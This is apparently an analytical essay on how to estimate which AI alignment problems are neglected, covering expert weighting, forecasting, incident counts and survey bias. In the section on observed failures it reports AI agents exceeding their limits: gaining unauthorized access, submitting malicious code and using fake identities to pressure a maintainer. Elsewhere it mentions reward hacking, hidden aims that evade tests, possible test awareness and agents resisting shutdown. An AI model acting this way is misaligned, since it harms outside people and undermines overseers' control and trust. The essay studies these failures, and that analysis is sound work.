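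The gap between 20% and 0.12% is a factor of 167, but a difference in overall risk wouldn't by itself affect neglect ratios. The groups' different cruxes are more troubling, because people who would be swayed by different evidence probably also divide the risk differently among problems. The worried group's best cruxes mostly concerned alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of power-seeking AI. Both groups also found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, but it means the estimates within each group aren't fully independent.

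### Weighting experts by past accuracy

If experts continue to disagree, an analyst can give more weight to those who answer other questions well. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model, which Calleo (2026) describes in detail in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. Experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. The ideal seed question, according to the *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, is one whose answer nobody knows yet but everyone soon will.

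For each seed question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, meaning that the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being lower. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high figure. The model measures the distance from this pattern by

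$$T = 2\sum_k n_k \ln\frac{n_k}{N p_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $n_k$ the number of true values in range $k$, and $p_k$ the proportion that should fall there. It converts $T$ into an accuracy score, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A separate score for informativeness rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the analyst can drop anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off.

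In this hypothetical example with 20 seed questions, all three experts stay in.

| Expert | True values in each range | Accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 83% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 16% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 1% |

C gives the narrowest ranges but is badly overconfident, since eight of the 20 true values fall outside them. Suppose A, B and C put a research problem's share of importance at 10%, 30% and 60%, and the problem gets 10% of the attention. Its neglect ratio is 3.3 with equal weights and 1.4 with the model's weights.

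These weights assume that the seed questions are independent. Calleo shows that if the questions share a common driver, the model scores experts too low, because one surprise can make many of their answers wrong at once. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions in the example carry only as much information as ten independent ones, then with the same answers, C's accuracy score rises to 0.10, C's weight rises to 13%, and the neglect ratio becomes 2.4.

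Seed questions about AI would be especially prone to this, since so many depend on the general pace of progress. Adding more questions from the same area has limited value. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that the model probably needs more than ten questions to work well, so an analyst has few to spare.

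*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that the World Health Organization used the model to estimate how much of the burden of certain diseases comes from food. Only four of the 72 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. Performance weights beat equal weights in 69% of 112 panels, compared with 97% in a set of earlier studies. But these comparisons tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this may favour the method.

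Aspinall and colleagues had no practical way to test the weights on new questions, but they cite other work in which performance weights still did better. In Calleo's simulations, performance weights beat equal weights on new questions by 13% to 19%, but most of the advantage disappeared when the model also set the cut-off, which usually left nearly all the weight with one or two experts.

The classical model works best when the seed questions resemble the question of interest. An expert who can estimate how much rice people eat in South East Asia may well be good at estimating how much arsenic they get from it. Nobody knows whether someone who can forecast benchmark scores is good at judging the importance of eliciting latent knowledge. The tournament gives little reason to think so, because weighting its participants by accuracy would have changed their average view of long-run risk mainly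 by chance.

### Predicting other people's predictions

We can never measure the fraction of a risk that solving a problem would remove, because we can't observe the same world with and without the research. Ordinary conditional forecasts don't supply it either. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster might expect more deaths if the government imposes a mandate, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Similarly, a forecaster might think a catastrophe more likely if AI companies triple their spending on interpretability, because they would probably do that after a serious scare.

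Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to assume that the policy is imposed immediately, with everything else equal. To reward careful answers, they split forecasters with good records into two groups and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median. In an experiment with resolvable questions, people paid similarly did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and better than a control group. They then asked superforecasters to estimate how much each of 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. An analyst could use the same design to estimate how much solving each alignment problem would reduce risk.

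But a forecaster who earns money by matching others has a reason to hide an unpopular opinion. Someone who thinks a problem has 40% of total importance, but expects the other group's median to be 10%, would lose money by answering 40%. Lehmann illustrates the same incentive with a game in which two players earn points for labelling an image identically. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. If most people underrate a neglected problem, this kind of scoring will tend to hide its neglect.

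To address private information, Karger and colleagues argue that a forecaster who has read an obscure article should assume that the others on the team know about it too. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. This reasoning works for facts that persuade everyone who learns them, but most disputes about alignment are about arguments that both sides already know. Their case that forecasters will make an honest effort also assumes that careful people expect other careful people to reach the same answer, but the participants in the adversarial collaboration were still 20 percentage points apart after eight weeks of careful work.

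The experiment is also weaker evidence than it appears, because participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, not of people like themselves, and Lehmann suggests that they may have treated those forecasts as a close substitute for the truth. After reviewing more than 25 ways to reward honesty when the correct answers are unknown, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. Tetlock (2022) is more optimistic. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that forecasts of existential risk need such measures because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. That is a good reason to keep testing them, but for now an importance scale built this way mostly measures what one group expects another to believe.

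### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans, so an analyst could ask one of them instead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In a separate contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the 0.26-point gap was far from statistically significant.

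Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark's comparison uses human forecasts from 2024. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, forecasters could see the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before their answers were due. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Superforecasters also saw the price, so this doesn't refute the claim of parity, but it suggests that many systems depend heavily on other people's estimates.

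No independent measure exists of how important an alignment problem is, so an AI forecaster has to rely mainly on the alignment literature. The forecaster learned from the same papers and forum posts as the researchers it would be checking, and most of that text is about the problems that already get the most attention. Its agreement with the field is therefore weak evidence that the field is right. Disagreement would be somewhat more informative, but it might only reflect a dissenting essay in the training data.

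Forecasters also have no record of skill at this kind of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI forecasters at least as good as top humans on traditional questions, but notes that we still have to learn how their performance declines on other types, such as conditional forecasts.

The main advantage of AI forecasters is that they are faster and cheaper than people. A team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, while an analyst can run an AI forecaster on the same question hundreds of times with different lists of scenarios and see how much its answers depend on the list. The analyst can also run it with and without the field's published priorities in the prompt, much as the institute ran its baseline models with and without the price. If adding the priorities moves the importance shares towards them, the system is probably copying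 them. If the shares don't move, the system may still have learned the priorities in training.

### Questions that would separate alignment problems

Forecasts would be more useful for judging neglect if the questions distinguished between alignment problems. Progress on a benchmark makes almost every problem more urgent, so it says little about their relative importance. A better question has an answer that would raise the importance of some problems compared with others. It should also depend on a finding or an event, not on whether a particular person thinks a milestone has passed. These three would do reasonably well:

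1. Before 1 January 2029, will METR or a government AI institute report that a publicly released model had been pursuing a hidden aim that its developer's behavioural tests had missed? A yes would raise the importance of interpretability and eliciting latent knowledge.
2. Of the first ten AI accidents after 1 January 2027 that cost at least $10 million and lead to a published official investigation, how many will investigators attribute mainly to a system exploiting a flaw in its assigned target? A high number would raise the importance of preventing reward hacking.
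3. Before 1 January 2029, will a company or government confirm that an AI agent, outside any test, kept itself running for at least 24 hours after its operators tried to shut it down? A yes would raise the importance of reliable shutdown and of preventing models from copying themselves.

To see how an answer would change a neglect ratio, suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that hidden aims are the main danger and uses that figure as the problem's share of importance. The problem gets 20% of the attention, so its ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. The forecaster thinks the first question has a 60% chance of a yes if hidden aims are the main danger and a 15% chance if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, a yes would raise the probability that hidden aims are the main danger to 63% and the ratio to 3.2, while a no would lower them to 17% and 0.84.

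The first question has a weakness, however, because a model that hides its aim well enough produces a no. If the chances of a yes are only 20% and 5%, a yes raises the share to 63%, but a no lowers it to just 27%. Forecasters should publish these conditional chances along with their forecasts. Otherwise, both sides can decide what the result meant after they see it.

### Forecasts and the four tests

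Forecasters can measure harm in a common unit such as deaths or dollars, but a threshold can easily distort comparisons. The panel's question about major harm treated 50 deaths and $100 billion in damage as equivalent, which implies a value of $2 billion per death. An importance scale would require forecasters to estimate the expected harm from each problem, which none of these projects had them do.

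The main strength of forecasts is that they can be checked against observed events. Of the people whose estimates we have considered so far, only forecasters regularly find out that they were wrong, as they did about the Mathematical Olympiad. But the check covers just the questions that have resolved, and we don't know how much of the skill it measures carries over to questions about extinction or the importance of interpretability.

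Superforecasters mostly work outside alignment research, so they are fairly separate from the people whose priorities are in question. The people who commission the forecasts are less separate. Open Philanthropy, which also funds alignment research, paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff referred some of the worried participants. Whoever writes the questions also decides which problems can gain or lose importance from the answers.

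A question needs fixed wording and a deadline before anyone forecasts it, so it is hard to adjust the measure after seeing the result. But a critic can still get a high or low estimate of AI risk by choosing whether to quote the worried group's 20% or the skeptics' 0.12%. The record so far doesn't show which group is the better judge.

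## Counting failures that have already happened

Forecasts about AI can take decades to resolve, but analysts can count the many AI failures that have already happened. Such a count is the closest substitute for disease burden, because epidemiologists also start from recorded deaths and illnesses.

A raw count of failures is of little use for judging importance. The analyst first has to define a case clearly enough that two people going through the same records would count the same events. The analyst also needs the number of occasions on which the failure could have occurred, to turn the count into a rate, a severity scale, so that a nuisance doesn't count as much as a death, and the proportion of failures that anyone notices. Health statistics mostly provide all four, at least roughly, but counts of AI failures usually lack two or more.

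### Incident databases

The best-known record is the AI Incident Database, which collects "harms or near harms realized in the real world" through the use of AI. A tracker described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* uses a language model to sort 1,600 of these incidents by risk, cause and severity. The OECD's monitor lists far more cases, about 18,100, partly because it includes hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet done so. OECD classifiers counted a news article about AI's potential for espionage as a hazard.

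Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts into categories the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. The table compares them with the 109 in Atherton's previous roundup, with some of the earlier categories merged to match.

| Type of incident | Added February–April 2026 | Added May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
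| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 10 | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Sexual images | 11 | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or bad advice | 9 | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Public authorities and automated decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Economic harms and profiling | 3 | 5 |

Atherton warns against reading the figures as evidence that failures of physical systems more than doubled in three months, because many of the events are older and the clusters partly reflect what the database's staff chose to research. For example, after seeing reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local news there and worked backwards. As a result, 14 of the 25 political incidents in the later batch concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people.

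In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, people who misuse AI cause the most incidents, mainly through fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Failures of the AI systems themselves come second. The tracker attributes the overwhelming majority of these failures to systems that weren't capable or robust enough, so misalignment, which belongs to the same group, can account for only a small number of incidents. Systems that generate video, voices or images account for about half of all reported incidents.

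These counts depend on what gets reported, because the database is, as Booth (2026) puts it in TIME, a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. A fraud usually has a victim who notices the missing money and may talk to the police or a journalist, but when a coding agent games its own tests, perhaps nobody learns that anything went wrong. Someone who used the counts to measure importance without allowing for this difference would conclude that alignment research gets far too much attention and deepfake scams far too little.

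The database also doesn't measure how much people use AI. The security consultancy RockCyber cites 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by 22%.

Every incident counts once, however serious. A scam that used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy has one entry, and so does a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. The MIT tracker rates severity, but reviewers disagree about the ratings. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several AI models met the low standard of matching the reviewers' eventual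 consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other.

### How often models misbehave

AI companies and evaluators keep logs, so they can report how many sessions they searched as well as how many failures they found.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access and switched off their developers' cyber safeguards. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the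 ten runs involved Mythos 5.

Anthropic had by then found other cases in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI has released for its internal coding agents.

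| Records | Number searched | Failures found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK test, Mythos 5 | 43 runs | 9 runs | 21% |
| UK test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 runs | 1 run | 3% |
| UK test, five other models | 44 runs | None | 0% |
| Anthropic, first search | 141,000 transcripts | 3 incidents | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic, widest search | 481 million transcripts | 4 incidents | 1 in 120 million |
| OpenAI, five months to March 2026 | Tens of millions of sessions | About 1,000 moderate alerts, none at the highest level | Under 1 in 10,000 |

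These rates aren't comparable. Anthropic's two searches cover largely the same incidents, yet their rates differ by a factor of about 2,600. The first search covered hacking tests in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet, while the wider one included a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work. The right denominator is the number of sessions in which the failure could have happened, so the first rate is closer to what we want. OpenAI's alerts make failures look too common, since many came from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

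The UK figures depend on the definition of a case. The institute catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in the ten runs, but most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. An analyst could therefore report 19 failures, ten or only a few. The runs also affected each other, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task without exceeding its limits, which probably raised the rate. The institute says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

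It is also debatable whether an attack counts if the model believed its target wasn't real. In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which describes recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. This fits the definition in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), where alignment includes respecting the limits a model has been given.

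A count of zero needs to be interpreted as carefully as a high one. If a failure doesn't occur in $n$ independent runs, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about $3/n$. For the five other models in the UK test, that limit is about 7%, so their zero counts are compatible with the 3% rate observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed research sabotage in four frontier models, but that result applies only to those models and tests. Similarly, OpenAI's clean record at the highest alert level ended in March. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by July, limited internal use of a longer-running model had produced new failures that the company's earlier tests hadn't captured, and that OpenAI temporarily withdrew access.

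### How detection distorts a count

Even with a good denominator, a count misleads if people notice some failures more easily than others. Suppose failures A and B are equally harmful and each occur 100 times in a million sessions. Reviewers detect 80% of A and 5% of B, so they count 80 cases of A and 5 of B. As in the earlier example of a field with two problems, A gets 90% of the research attention and B gets 10%.

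| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 100 | 100 |
| Cases detected | 80 | 5 |
| Share of detected cases | 94% | 6% |
| Share of attention | 90% | 10% |
| Neglect ratio from detected cases | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| Neglect ratio from actual cases | 0.56 | 5 |

B is badly neglected, but the count makes it look as though B gets too much attention. This error is systematic, because researchers who study a failure write tests for it, learn its signs and teach others to recognize it, which improves detection where researchers already look. The count therefore reflects the pattern of attention it was supposed to judge. Burden figures have a milder form of this weakness.

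Dividing each count by its detection rate corrects for this, giving 80/0.8 and 5/0.05, or 100 cases of each failure. But with only five detected cases of B, chance alone makes any actual number from about 30 to 230 plausible, even if the 5% rate is exactly right. If the analyst wrongly thinks reviewers catch 10% of B, the estimate falls to 50. The correction can't be used for a failure that nobody has ever detected, because there is no count to correct.

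Epidemiologists often estimate missing cases by comparing two independent lists. Suppose one team finds 40 cases, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%, so its own 40 cases are probably about 40% of the total, which would be about 100. The method would work for AI transcripts too, but only if the teams search independently. If both look for the same familiar signs, they might have 24 cases in common, and the estimate would drop to 50.

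Searches also tend to follow embarrassing discoveries. After its first three incidents, Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts that its search had missed, then widened the search to 481 million. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the UK institute went back over about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. These responses were sensible, but they mean that the record of unauthorized hacking will soon be far more complete than the record of failures that haven't yet embarrassed anyone.

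### Comparing research with recorded harm

Two studies from 2025 tried to compare AI research with real-world harm. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading AI companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help classify 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, then searched titles and abstracts for keywords from eight high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright, and behavioural risks such as persuasion. These areas accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

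Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI in use. Their percentages overstate the gap because they are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which aren't about safety. The study's figures imply that the eight areas make up roughly 17% of safety papers.

The study also doesn't measure how much harm each area causes, so nobody can calculate a neglect ratio from it. Its evidence of harm is mainly lawsuits, including nearly 30 over copyright and several against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only about five papers dealt with copyright. But lawsuits are a poor measure of importance, because people sue when they know about a loss and can identify someone to blame, and publishers can afford lawyers. The study is more convincing about addiction to chatbots and relationships with them, which none of the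 papers covered. When a topic gets no attention, even a rough case for its importance is enough to show neglect, provided the keyword search didn't miss relevant papers.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, used incident counts. They examined how 264 AI vendors handle outside reports of security flaws, and compared this with 320 incidents involving 47 of the vendors and with papers from four computer security conferences. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such problems. More than a third of vendors have no channel for reporting flaws.

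The researchers' priorities also didn't match the incidents. Over half of the papers studied attacks on the model itself, such as inputs designed to fool it, tampering with its training data, or copying it by querying it repeatedly. The most similar types of incident made up 29% of all incidents, so the neglect ratio for this research is at most about 0.6.

That conclusion is fragile. Security conferences rarely publish research on discrimination, so a sample from other venues would have looked quite different. Piao and colleagues also point out that the database favours newsworthy events, and that companies may fix security flaws quietly and attackers may go unnoticed. If other incidents were about two and a half times as likely as attacks to reach the database, the ratio would rise to about 1. That is a much smaller difference in detection than the sixteenfold one in the example of failures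 A and B.

Both studies suggest that researchers pay too little attention to harm that users already experience. But their agreement isn't strong confirmation, because lawsuits and press reports tend to miss the same hidden failures. Neither study compares how important different alignment problems are.

### Failures that need more capable systems

A more basic objection is that counts cover only past failures. The catastrophes in many threat models would require systems more capable than today's, so their count is zero however likely or unlikely they are. Epidemiologists can project the burden of heart disease because hearts will work much as they did in the last decade, but a new AI model can do things that no earlier model could. The UK institute, for example, had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly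 enough as capabilities advanced.

The best reply is that researchers predicted some failures before they saw them in practice. They had long warned of reward hacking when, in 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, described an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. By 2025, according to Strauss and colleagues, AI companies ranked reward hacking among their highest risks. The UK institute says that deception in pursuit of a goal was also "largely theoretical" until recently. Once such a failure appears, researchers can run the same test on each new model and see whether the rate rises.

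This reply is correct, but two predictions that came true don't show how often such predictions come true. To estimate that, someone would have to take a list of failures that researchers foresaw in, say, 2016 and check every item, including those that never appeared. The failures most likely to be missing are those in which a system successfully hides what it is doing, and it would be hard to tell whether they had not happened or had gone unnoticed.

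A falling rate can also be hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether this is due to improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. Even a reliable rate doesn't measure importance, because an analyst still needs a threat model to estimate, from small deceptions today, the expected harm from large ones later.

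### Observed failures and the four tests

Incidents have no common unit of harm. An analyst could convert some of them into deaths or dollars, but near misses have no obvious equivalent in either. The 19 actions in the UK test caused no known harm, although the institute says that several came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance. To estimate their severity, an analyst has to guess what would have happened if the maintainer had been less careful.

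Counts do better on the second test than any other substitute because they consist of observed events. Two people who disagree about how many runs went wrong can check the transcripts. But this advantage applies only to failures that somebody noticed.

How independent a count is depends on who does the counting. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its staff aren't the people whose research priorities are in question. Coefficient Giving, the alignment funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, partly funded the MIT tracker's validation study. AI companies count their own failures and mostly decide which totals to publish. It helps that Anthropic has given METR wide access to its transcripts for an outside investigation. Strauss and colleagues work for the AI Disclosures Project, and disclosure is one of the eight areas they consider under-researched.

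Finally, a count is easy to adjust after seeing the result. Atherton's spring roundup had separate categories for failures of AI agents and for malicious cyber operations, and the next one combined them. A critic can also choose between 1,600 incidents and 18,100, or between a rate of one in 47,000 and one in 120 million. Anyone using incidents to argue that a problem is neglected should name the database, period, categories and denominator before counting, and publish the result even if there are hardly any cases.

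## Checking whether an estimate is independent of the field it judges

Incident counts depend on which failures people thought to look for, and the other substitutes for disease burden depend even more directly on judgment. The people making these judgments often work in AI safety. They may judge well, but a critic who thinks the field has the wrong priorities has no reason to accept importance estimates based on those priorities. An analyst therefore has to find out how the field could have influenced an estimate, and whether that influence would change a neglect ratio or cancel out.

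### How a field's priorities get into an estimate

People usually join a field because they already think its subject matters. Someone who reads the arguments about AI takeover and finds them weak will probably work on something else, and a survey of AI safety researchers won't reach them. The average risk estimate would then be high whether the arguments were good or bad. Open recruitment, as in the Delphi study that let experts nominate themselves, can have a similar effect.

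Researchers who joined for different reasons may still have read the same essays. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when a second opinion adds anything to a first. Suppose that X believes a hypothesis $H$, for example that the field neglects a certain problem, and that Y agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(\text{Y agrees} \mid \text{X believes } H \text{, and } H \text{ is true})}{P(\text{Y agrees} \mid \text{X believes } H \text{, and } H \text{ is false})}.$$

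If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, this fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This holds even if Y follows X only 40% of the time in both cases.

Suppose an expert endorses a true claim of neglect 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. For a listener who starts at even odds, one endorsement raises the probability of neglect to 60%, and ten independent endorsements raise it to 98%. If nine of the ten experts took their view from the first, the probability stays at 60%. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle that such agreement carries no weight, and objects that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Real researchers are probably somewhere between copying and full independence. Many of them look for flaws in an essay before accepting it, which makes them more likely to accept a good one,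 so their agreement is some evidence, though weaker than the same number of independent endorsements.

An estimate also depends on which risks respondents are asked to rate. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Risk Repository, a classification of more than 700 risks that its compilers found in 65 documents. Its 24 categories correspond to the 24 risks in the Delphi study. A danger that none of the 65 documents described has no category, so even a panel of complete outsiders would overlook it if they worked from the same list.

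Finally, a researcher's salary, grants and reputation may depend on the answer. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of studies funded by drug companies did. An interest that a whole field shares is harder to detect than one company's, because the colleagues an outsider would ask for a second opinion share it.

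These four influences need different remedies, and a bigger sample from the same field helps with none of them. Anonymity makes it easier for respondents to say that their own speciality is unimportant, but it doesn't help if they have all read the same work. Recruiting outsiders changes who answers but not the categories.

### What AI safety leaders want more of

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. The median respondent saw an even chance that AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs would exist by 2033.

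The organizers also asked whether, "on the current margin", people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into several kinds of risk, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected highly capable AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. Respondents also chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy was among the most popular choices, as was policy and governance. Technical AI safety research came tenth of 14, chosen by 15%.

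When the organizers published these figures, a commenter objected that they had chosen attendees partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, and had then put memos promoting human takeover as a priority on the reading list. The commenter thought the survey mostly amplified existing voices from a group that accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. The objection applies if someone cites the figures to argue that alignment research isn't neglected, as they easily could.

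One organizer replied that the event did select for concern about existential risk, and that some people had answered after seeing the agenda and the memos. But the organizers had soon started ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and some they had promoted at the start ranked low. The organizer also thought many respondents had answered before reading the memos, and pointed out that people in the field already disagreed about how to divide its resources.

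This reply is reasonable about the memos, but it doesn't answer the objection about invitations, because the organizers had also invited the people who voted for the memos. The memos' influence is easy to check by timing. If respondents who answered before the memos went up were just as keen on work against human takeover as those who answered later, the memos can't have had much effect. Earlier reading is a bigger worry, since leaders in a small field have had years to influence each other.

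Shared influences also make the averages less precise than they look. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1, 59 independent respondents would give a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so the −0.14 would be indistinguishable from zero and the +0.78 would be clearly positive. But if the correlation between respondents' errors were just 0.1, the 59 would provide about as much information as nine independent people. The margin would grow to two thirds of a point, and the +0.78 would be barely distinguishable from zero.

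Even a perfectly representative survey with this question couldn't provide a scale of importance. One respondent thought all the issues were extremely important and deserved more support, so they focused on "which ones seem most neglected". Dividing such answers by the attention each issue receives would count neglect twice. The commenter who objected to the invitations also suspected that some respondents assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another, while others asked for more of everything.

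A respondent could, without contradiction, believe that misaligned takeover is the greatest danger and still want slightly less work on it, if it already gets most of the effort. The survey therefore records the leaders' verdicts on neglect but not the importance estimates behind them. The verdict on misaligned takeover is still somewhat informative, because we would normally expect people who joined the field out of fear of misaligned AI to ask for more work on it.

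### Which biases change a neglect ratio

The overall level of risk cancels out of a neglect ratio, so the leaders' 25% could be ten times too high without making any ratio wrong, provided the risk from every threat model is exaggerated by the same factor.

On a points scale, however, enthusiastic raters who add the same amount to every score make problems look more alike than they are. If two problems deserve scores of 4 and 2, for example, and raters add a point to each, the first problem's share of the total falls from 67% to 62.5%.

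Selecting raters for concern about one particular threat biases the estimate more. If a threat model deserves 30% of the importance and its raters joined the field because of it, they might double its weight. Its share would then rise to 46% after the weights are rescaled to sum to 100%. If the corresponding problem gets 30% of the attention, its ratio of importance to attention would rise from 1 to 1.5.

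The most serious bias for judging neglect is one that follows attention itself. Suppose the rating that a problem receives is

$$m_i = c\, w_i\, x_i^{\beta},$$

where $w_i$ is its true importance, $x_i$ the attention it gets, and $c$ a constant that inflates all ratings equally. The exponent $\beta$ describes how strongly attention affects the ratings. At 0 it has no effect, and at 1 a problem with twice the attention gets twice the rating it deserves. To obtain the measured neglect ratio $\hat r_i$, the analyst divides the rating by attention, which gives

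$$\hat r_i \propto \frac{m_i}{x_i} \propto w_i\, x_i^{\beta-1}.$$

The constant $c$ no longer appears, but $\beta$ remains. The table applies this to two equally important problems, A and B, which get 90% and 10% of the attention.

| β | Measured importance of A / B | Neglect ratio of A | Neglect ratio of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 / 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75 / 25 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 0 (no bias) | 50 / 50 | 0.56 | 5 |
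| −0.5 | 25 / 75 | 0.28 | 7.5 |

At $\beta = 1$, the ratings show no neglect of B. At 0.5 they show half of the true neglect, and at −0.5 they show one and a half times as much as there is.

Favoring one's own topic is enough to produce a positive $\beta$. Suppose 90 researchers work on A and 10 on B, and each assigns 60% of the importance to their own problem and 40% to the other. Their average is 58% for A and 42% for B, which gives a $\beta$ of about 0.15. If they assign 80% to their own problem, the average is 74% to 26%, and $\beta$ is close to 0.5. If they all think only their own problem matters, the average matches the head count.

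A negative $\beta$ is plausible when raters like to be contrarian, or when they are asked what is important and name whatever seems to have too few people working on it. The respondent who focused on neglected issues did something like this.

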